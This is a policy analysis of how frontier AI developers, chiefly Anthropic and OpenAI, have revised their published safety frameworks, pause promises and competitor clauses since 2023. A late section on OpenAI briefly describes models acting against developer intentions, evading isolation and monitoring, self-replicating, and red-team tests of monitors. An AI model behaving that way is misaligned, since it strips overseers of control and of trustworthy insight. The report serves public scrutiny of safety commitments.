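# Changes in safety commitments at frontier AI labs and incentives to disclose them

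## What do frontier AI developers promise, and what counts as a change?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have published promises about how they will test these models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and withhold them if the danger is too great. In this field, a commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Developers made their first commitments in short pledges to governments. They later wrote longer policies of their own, called safety frameworks, which they revise often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite these documents and what they tell readers about the changes, counts nine versions of Anthropic's framework by July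 2026.

### From pledges to frameworks

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as eight promises. The companies would have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also label AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulation covered the same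 issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

A small edit to a promise's scope can matter more than a new promise. In July, the promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the White House text that eight more companies signed in September, instead set the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a company at the frontier. But for a company some way behind, such as Cohere or Stability AI, the July wording might have covered nothing it was about to build, while the September wording covered its next flagship.

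On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations went further by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

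Three of the sixteen already had such a document. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Others wrote theirs close to the deadline. Seven of the frameworks in Zhu's collection are dated between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the French summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. In late 2025, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

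### How a framework works

The core of most frameworks is a set of if-then rules. If a test shows that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability (the capability threshold), the developer must have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards are missing, the consequence is usually a delay.

Larkfield, an invented developer, has one rule. If a model at least doubles the rate at which biology students produce a workable plan for making a known pathogen, Larkfield will not release it until a filter stops 99% of such requests under attack by an outside team. Before a launch, Larkfield gives eighty students the task. Six of the forty with only the internet succeed, compared with eighteen of the forty who also have the model. The success rate has tripled, so the model is over the threshold. The outside team then sends a thousand disguised requests, and sixty get past the filter. The filter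 has stopped 94%, short of the required 99%, so Larkfield delays the launch. Engineers retrain the filter, and only seven requests get through in a second attack. Larkfield then releases the model with a system card, a report that describes the tests and the safeguards.

Larkfield's rule contains a pause commitment, a promise to stop if the safeguards are not ready, but it covers only release. Larkfield could still train a stronger model during the delay. Some real frameworks set separate conditions for release and further development. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy), both before and after applying safeguards. After safeguards, a model had to be rated "medium" or below to be released and "high" or below to be developed further. OpenAI could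 therefore keep developing a model rated "high" but could not release it.

Of the twelve frameworks METR tabulated, all describe safeguards for deployment, nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

Real rules are also much less binding than Larkfield's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents for the nonprofit SaferAI against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. This is a harsh standard for a field a few years old, as they partly concede, but their observations about wording do not depend on it. Most of the developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for large decisions like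 pausing development. If Larkfield's rule said only that it "may consider" a delay, Larkfield could consider one, decide against it and release the model after the 94% result, and no reader could show that it had broken the rule.

### Text, practice and account

People who argue about safety commitments often conflate three things that can change. The first is the text of the commitment. The second is the company's practice, meaning what its staff actually test, secure and withhold. The third is the company's public account of either, in changelogs, announcements and system cards.

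A developer can make a new promise without changing its practice. At the Bletchley Park summit in the UK in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access as of late April 2024. This evidence is second-hand, and because it describes a single moment, it may reflect delay as much as refusal.

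A developer can also change its practice without changing the text of its framework. Suppose Larkfield cuts its trial from eighty students to ten. The framework still promises a trial, and Larkfield still runs one, but the result is now mostly noise. Comparing documents would not reveal this change.

A developer can change its framework without announcing it. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file with a new one under the same version number, 1.1, and published no notice of the change. Zhu found that, among other edits, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that only matched the frontier. The edit does not show whether Meta then tested any model differently.

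A company's public account of its safety practices can also change when the practices themselves do not. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments, using only what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Eleven scored zero on the security of model weights, which means that the search found no adequate public document, not that the weights were unguarded. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and any of the eleven could have raised its score by describing security measures it had installed years before. The public record can also shrink while the rules stay the same. Anthropic keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog describes four versions, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Their absence did not affect the rules in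 force, but it left readers unable to check the changelog.

### Five kinds of change to the text

Zhu compares two versions of a framework by looking in the newer one for a counterpart to each commitment in the older one. If the obligation is the same, the commitment is labeled retained, however much the company has reworded or renumbered it. Otherwise, it gets one of five other labels. Larkfield's rule can illustrate all five.

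| Change | What it means | Larkfield's next version |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | The commitment binds more tightly or covers more | The filter must stop 99.9% of requests |
| Weakened | It binds less tightly or covers less | "Will not release" becomes "may delay release" |
| Removed | It has no counterpart in the new version | The rule on pathogens is gone |
| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations | The rule becomes advice to the whole industry |
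| Added | It has no counterpart in the old version | A new rule covers cyberattacks |

A change that weakens a commitment can look routine. Microsoft had promised an explicit discussion of its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Removals can also be easy to miss, because no new text replaces the old. Anthropic had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, but version 3.0 of its policy, also from February 2026, no longer includes that promise.

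Relocating a promise to another document often weakens it. The same Anthropic revision dropped a passage on security audits in which the company anticipated periodic testing by "industry-renowned" expert attackers. Zhu traces the passage to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes regular tests and independent review but has no such language about the attackers. It therefore seems fair that Zhu counts relocations, along with weakenings and removals, as changes that loosen a framework, although a reader who cares only whether a promise survives somewhere might count differently. Mixed cases also require judgement. If Larkfield raised the filter standard to 99.9% but applied it to fewer models, the change would count as a weakening under Zhu's rule, whatever its net effect.

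The labels record how tightly a promise binds a company, not how safe the company is, and some early rules were not worth keeping. xAI's framework of December 2025 accepted a model for deployment if it was dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, an honesty benchmark. In June 2026, xAI replaced this threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu coded the change as a weakening, which is correct under his rules because readers can no longer check a figure, but the old threshold seems to have provided little protection.

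### Why a revision is not a breach

A developer breaches a commitment when it acts against the text in force, and revises a commitment when it replaces that text. Every framework allows revision. The Seoul commitments also say that signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. There are decent reasons for such clauses. OpenAI called its first framework a "living document" and described its estimates of risk levels and thresholds as "speculative". In 2023 nobody had much experience measuring whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, and a company that could never correct a bad threshold would have good reason not to publish one.

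Developers that are free to revise their policies still have duties about how they do it. In the version of its policy that METR surveyed, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Changing its practice before updating the document would have broken that promise, even if the new rule was better. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which include a clause about giving reasons, but Zhu found no published account of any of its four revisions. That is hard to reconcile with the commitments, whatever the merits of the revisions.

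A promise that a developer can rewrite barely binds it. Larkfield, stuck at 94%, could lower its standard to 90% just before the launch without breaching anything. The consequences of being seen to do so restrain Larkfield, but they depend on whether anyone notices the change and can tell whether it corrects a flawed standard or weakens the commitment. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell the difference without changelogs and stated reasons.

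### Who relies on the text

Changes to these frameworks matter to regulators, auditors, businesses and investors. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to the frameworks, so regulators judge a company partly against wording that the company can amend. An auditor who works only from the current version will miss unannounced changes and treat the amended text as the baseline. Stelling and colleagues point out that businesses that build products on a frontier model take on some of its operational and legal risk. Investors are exposed as well. For both groups, the framework is one of the few public statements of what the developer will do when a test goes badly.

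A strict rule at one company is evidence that the rule is feasible, which makes it harder for rivals to call it impractical. But several developers measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip across the industry, as each company cites the previous company's release to justify its own.

Employees may depend on a framework's exact wording more than anyone else. OpenAI's framework lets any staff member raise a concern about a potential violation of the policy. If a company deletes a testing requirement from such a framework, an engineer who later sees the test skipped cannot report it as a violation.

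## How did Anthropic's promise to pause change?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, centered on a promise to stop building stronger models if the safeguards for them were not ready. The latest version on Anthropic's website keeps only a narrow part of that promise. Anthropic loosened the promise in October 2024 without mentioning the change in its changelog, but most press coverage treated version 3.0, of February 2026, as the moment Anthropic gave it up.

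### The pause of 2023

Version 1.0 defined ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safety procedures. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the procedures for their level. Scaling means training larger and more capable models, so the promise covered development as well as release.

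Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces a comment by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, in a long critique of the policy's later history. Hubinger was replying to a critic who had complained that the policy left unclear when Anthropic would pause. He said that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. He added that inadequate security alone could trigger a pause, and that Anthropic had promised to define the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3.

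The original promise to pause had one exception, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. A competitor that was merely ahead or careless would not have met that description.

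### Interim measures instead of a pause

Before it released version 2.0 of the policy on 15 October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these breaches of the letter of the policy had posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

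The pause also became more flexible. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that wording. Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky filter, would have had to delay its launch under the 2023 approach, but under the 2024 approach it could have launched on time by, for example, blocking every question about pathogens until it repaired the filter. That might be just as safe, but Larkfield would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and an outsider can check a missed launch date far more easily than an internal judgement about risk.

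The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven changes under version 2.0 but omits the change to the promise to pause. The entry opens by describing the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could defend that description, since interim measures also had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But a reader who relied on the changelog would have believed that the 2023 promise to pause was intact.

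Version 2.2 still had one true pause, which applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If a model in pretraining became as capable as one that already required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would stop training it until that standard was in place.

Anthropic also widened the escape clause so that it no longer required a bad actor. Williams and Freund report that, under the second version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the reasoning was that the competitor would already be posing a serious risk to the world, so Anthropic would add little to it. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation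 to the US government.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In version 2.1, dated 31 March, it dropped its promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. This appears to be the promise Hubinger had cited as proof that the policy would keep setting conditions for a pause. In the changelog, Anthropic recorded the decision and argued that thresholds do not come naturally in discrete levels. The shorter summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

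In version 2.2, of 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that its concern with weapons at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards) than from theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable, but a standard that is easier to meet is also less likely to force a pause, and Anthropic declared ASL-3 protections active for the first time later that month.

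### What remains in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced almost all of the previous version. Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore split its old requirements into plans it would carry out whatever its competitors did, and recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

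An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay. In version 3.4, the promise applies in two situations, both involving only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". In version 3.0, that meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same kind of strong argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

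These conditions leave many situations uncovered. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all approach this level, and one competitor has poor safeguards or keeps its safeguards secret. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and no strong evidence that everyone else is safe. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic does not mention any delay for less capable models. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these unilateral commitments.

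| Versions | If the safeguards are not ready | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Reduce interim risk to acceptable levels; pause pretraining if security falls short | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Delay only "highly capable" models, and only with a significant lead or demonstrably safe competitors | Part of the rule itself |

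Williams and Freund describe the underlying change as a reversed starting point. Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if others were careless. It now starts with a lower standard that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Most of the time, nobody knows what competitors are doing, so the lower standard now stays in force where the high one used to.

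### What moved out, and what came in

Anthropic most clearly weakened its commitment to security against governments. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least the "ASL-4" security standard, meant to stop a state from stealing the model's weights. In version 3.0, the equivalent standard, Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, appears only among the recommendations for the industry. For a model that capable, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, and publish what it finds.

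Anthropic also removed an earlier threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, because the security it required was already in place. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It therefore removed the threshold while becoming less confident that its models were below it. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly beyond its previous one.

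In exchange, version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. If it thinks AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world, and relies partly on the argument that competitors would impose that risk anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

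The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It says it will grade them publicly and try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

External review of the Risk Reports is optional for now. Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. Until then, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and evaluates its own work.

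### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. It presented version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, mostly as clarification. In that version, Anthropic added that it remained free to stop development or deployment even where the policy did not require it, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Companies are always free to stop, so this addition indicates Anthropic's attitude but does not commit it to anything.

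In version 3.2, of 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, replaced the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could help expert teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new one requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists that such a project would otherwise have to recruit. It is hard to say which threshold a real model would cross first.

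Version 3.4, of 8 July, revised the definition of automated AI research. Both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on this definition, because it is also the definition of "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not count as a dramatic acceleration, because the balance might continue. AI could therefore do a very large share of the work of building AI without triggering the promises to delay.

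In mid-November 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. Its record under the new system is short but decent. It published its second Risk Report on 14 August, about six months after the first, at the long end of the interval it had promised. By April it had met two Roadmap goals by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals involved starting or writing something, which is easier than reaching a given level of security.

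### The case for dropping the pause

In remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" when competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at much greater length. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he expected. He argues that a company bound by a mistaken rule puts effort into compliance that would have reduced more risk elsewhere.

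Karnofsky's main example contrasts two goals. The ASL-3 rules pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons, because the goal was difficult but within reach and many teams had to cooperate to meet it. The goal of security against states had no such effect. Williams and Freund note that he emphasizes how much work even ASL-3 took and claims that RAND's highest security level is not currently possible. He saw no way for Anthropic to reach such standards in the time available without halting development, perhaps for years. He also thought the old policy pressured the company not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

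Karnofsky also doubts that a pause under the old terms would come at a useful moment. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused while the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and give its competitors an advantage. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has privately written down circumstances that would call for one, but he does not want Anthropic to promise one in advance.

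Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also stress that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar.

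### The case against

Williams and Freund approve with reservations. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old policy would have caused a scandal. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports high risk and then releases the model. They worry that other developers will loosen their commitments too, but without publishing similar reports. They argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They say it could also have made more promises that depend on nobody else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

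Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting. But he told TIME he feared that losing a clear line could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Mowshowitz objects mainly that Anthropic's promises are now less reliable. He regards the new policy as a set of intentions, and thinks readers should decide how far they trust the company's leaders. He argues that only public anger at a broken promise enforced the old policy, and Karnofsky treats the expectation behind that anger as a defect to remove. He also finds a tension in Karnofsky's hopes for regulation. If governments find it easiest to require what companies have already agreed to do, companies that agree to less will make strict laws harder to pass.

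Even so, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on the new policy. Oliver Habryka, one of the harshest critics he quotes, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka also thinks the company should never have published the old policy and should be held accountable for doing so.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

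No one in this dispute has named a model that Anthropic trained or released while the version of the policy then in force required a pause. Version 3.0 was therefore a revision, not a breach. Williams and Freund observe that the escape clause had already made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

The escape clause is a weaker defence than it looks because Anthropic did not use it. The 2024 clause applied once a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation. In 2026 the company instead changed the rule for the future, and wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones pressed on, "has not yet arisen". Readers could not tell from the clause that Anthropic might drop the rule before such an emergency.

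Anthropic has a harder time defending what it let readers believe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and its successor both describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Hubinger maintains that his own remarks described the policy's limits at the time and did not guarantee that they would never change. That is a fair reading of one comment, but it does not answer Habryka's account of the other conversations. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that much of the original text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.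 Williams and Freund similarly conclude that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

For about a year, Anthropic gave outsiders a firmer account of the pause than the one under discussion inside the company. Thomas recalls early discussion of something like version 3.0, open to many Anthropic staff, in January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 after that, and said in version 2.2 that the required safeguards, including security against states, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Some of its staff already doubted this, and Karnofsky had been pressing for a change since February. These discussions were not yet a decision, however, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release.

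Critics are therefore right about the impression Anthropic gave, but wrong if they mean that it broke its own rules. People who relied on the pause, including those who joined the company partly because of it, still lost something real. They have some reason to be cautious about the new commitments too. For example, Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance access to unredacted Risk Reports, so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Less than five months later, Anthropic reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of the information. This time it listed the change in its changelog.

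## What have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed in their frameworks?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed thresholds, tests and approval procedures, whereas Anthropic's revisions centred on one promise. Some of the changes at these four labs alter only a word or two. OpenAI and xAI mostly loosened their frameworks. Google DeepMind loosened its framework in 2025 and mostly tightened it in 2026. Meta dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models but added dozens of new commitments.

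### OpenAI

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, with version 2. Of the 41 commitments Zhu traces from the Beta, 30 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, and two became stronger. OpenAI also added ten new commitments. In August 2026 it announced that it would rewrite the framework again.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower when retested with safeguards. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, assesses the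 safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision.

OpenAI thereby gave up a pass mark that outsiders could have held it to. In its changelog, OpenAI called the old method of re-running the tests "flawed" without saying why. One flaw is that a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous abilities and get a reassuring score, even if a simple jailbreak would bring the ability back. Under version 2, OpenAI must instead assess each safeguard separately and set a threshold for how well it has to work. This is probably a better way to find out whether a model is safe, but a worse way to show outsiders that it is, because OpenAI chooses the thresholds for each deployment and the framework does not contain them.

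OpenAI kept a commitment to pause development of the most dangerous models. Under version 2 of its framework, it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it must then apply such safeguards during development.

Version 2 also covers different dangers. OpenAI now fully tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, one of the Beta's four areas, did not qualify. The Beta rated a model "high" if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI gave an example in which such a model could not be released until safeguards were in place. Since April 2025, no level of persuasiveness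 has triggered any requirement in the framework.

OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle the risk through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well do more against everyday manipulation than the old threshold did, but none of them makes a release depend on a test result. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared as a heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026.

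Two other dangers moved to a lower tier, the Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not test for at every release. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is a fair reason not to promise public thresholds. The other is a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Under the Beta, a model that could do this profitably was "critical", and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards reduced the risk. In version 2, the listed response is to make this ability a tracked category again.

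At least one threshold became stricter. Under the Beta, a model reached "critical" in cyberattack if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", a standard that, taken literally, no model may ever meet. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems".

Under a footnote in version 2, models that OpenAI derives from one already judged to be below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. OpenAI might distil the original model (train a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run). Under the Beta, OpenAI would have tested as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. For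 these derived models, it now needs some sign of a change before it acts. This seems sensible for quantised models, since compression rarely makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning is a harder case because its purpose is to make a model better at something.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Version 2 introduced a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The Beta had nothing like it. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on these conditions:

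- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a reckless rival would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may mainly inconvenience legitimate biologists. The clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which also applied when a competitor was about to cross a threshold.

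The condition about staying more protective than the rival still lets a developer lower its standard a long way. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose filter must stop 99% of dangerous requests, adopted the same clause. If a competitor released an equally capable model whose filter stopped 60%, Larkfield could lower its standard to 70% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent this, and Larkfield itself would judge whether that condition was met. Public acknowledgement is therefore the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders would at least learn that the standard had dropped.

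A less prominent passage lets competitors' behaviour influence decisions without these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but a rival's weak safeguards could still make OpenAI's look sufficient in an ordinary review, without OpenAI having to invoke the competitor clause.

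### Misalignment inside OpenAI

OpenAI's most important new protection covers models it uses internally. Under the Beta, it wanted dependable evidence that a model would not start dangerous tasks uninstructed, but only to protect against "critical" risk. Under version 2, a model that reaches the High level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before OpenAI can use it on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to act alone for long periods and evade the systems that isolate and monitor it could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

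The framework gives examples of how OpenAI might test these safeguards but does not commit OpenAI to any of them. Red-teamers could train a hostile agent and check whether the monitors catch it, or run a model against weaker copies of the real security controls to see whether it breaks through. The rule is also narrower than its rationale, because the framework requires only security controls for a model that reaches High in self-improvement, even though such a model would do much of its work inside OpenAI. OpenAI says it might also require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model could carry out long attacks without human direction.

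### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Zhu counts 17 loosened and 7 strengthened commitments in version 3.0, and 6 loosened and 10 strengthened in version 3.1.

A short edit considerably changed Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published as the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the model must have "been used" to speed up development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The "2x" was only an example, but it indicated roughly what "substantially" meant, and the dates fixed a baseline. "Historical rates" could include a recent acceleration,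 in which case progress would have to speed up even more to meet the threshold.

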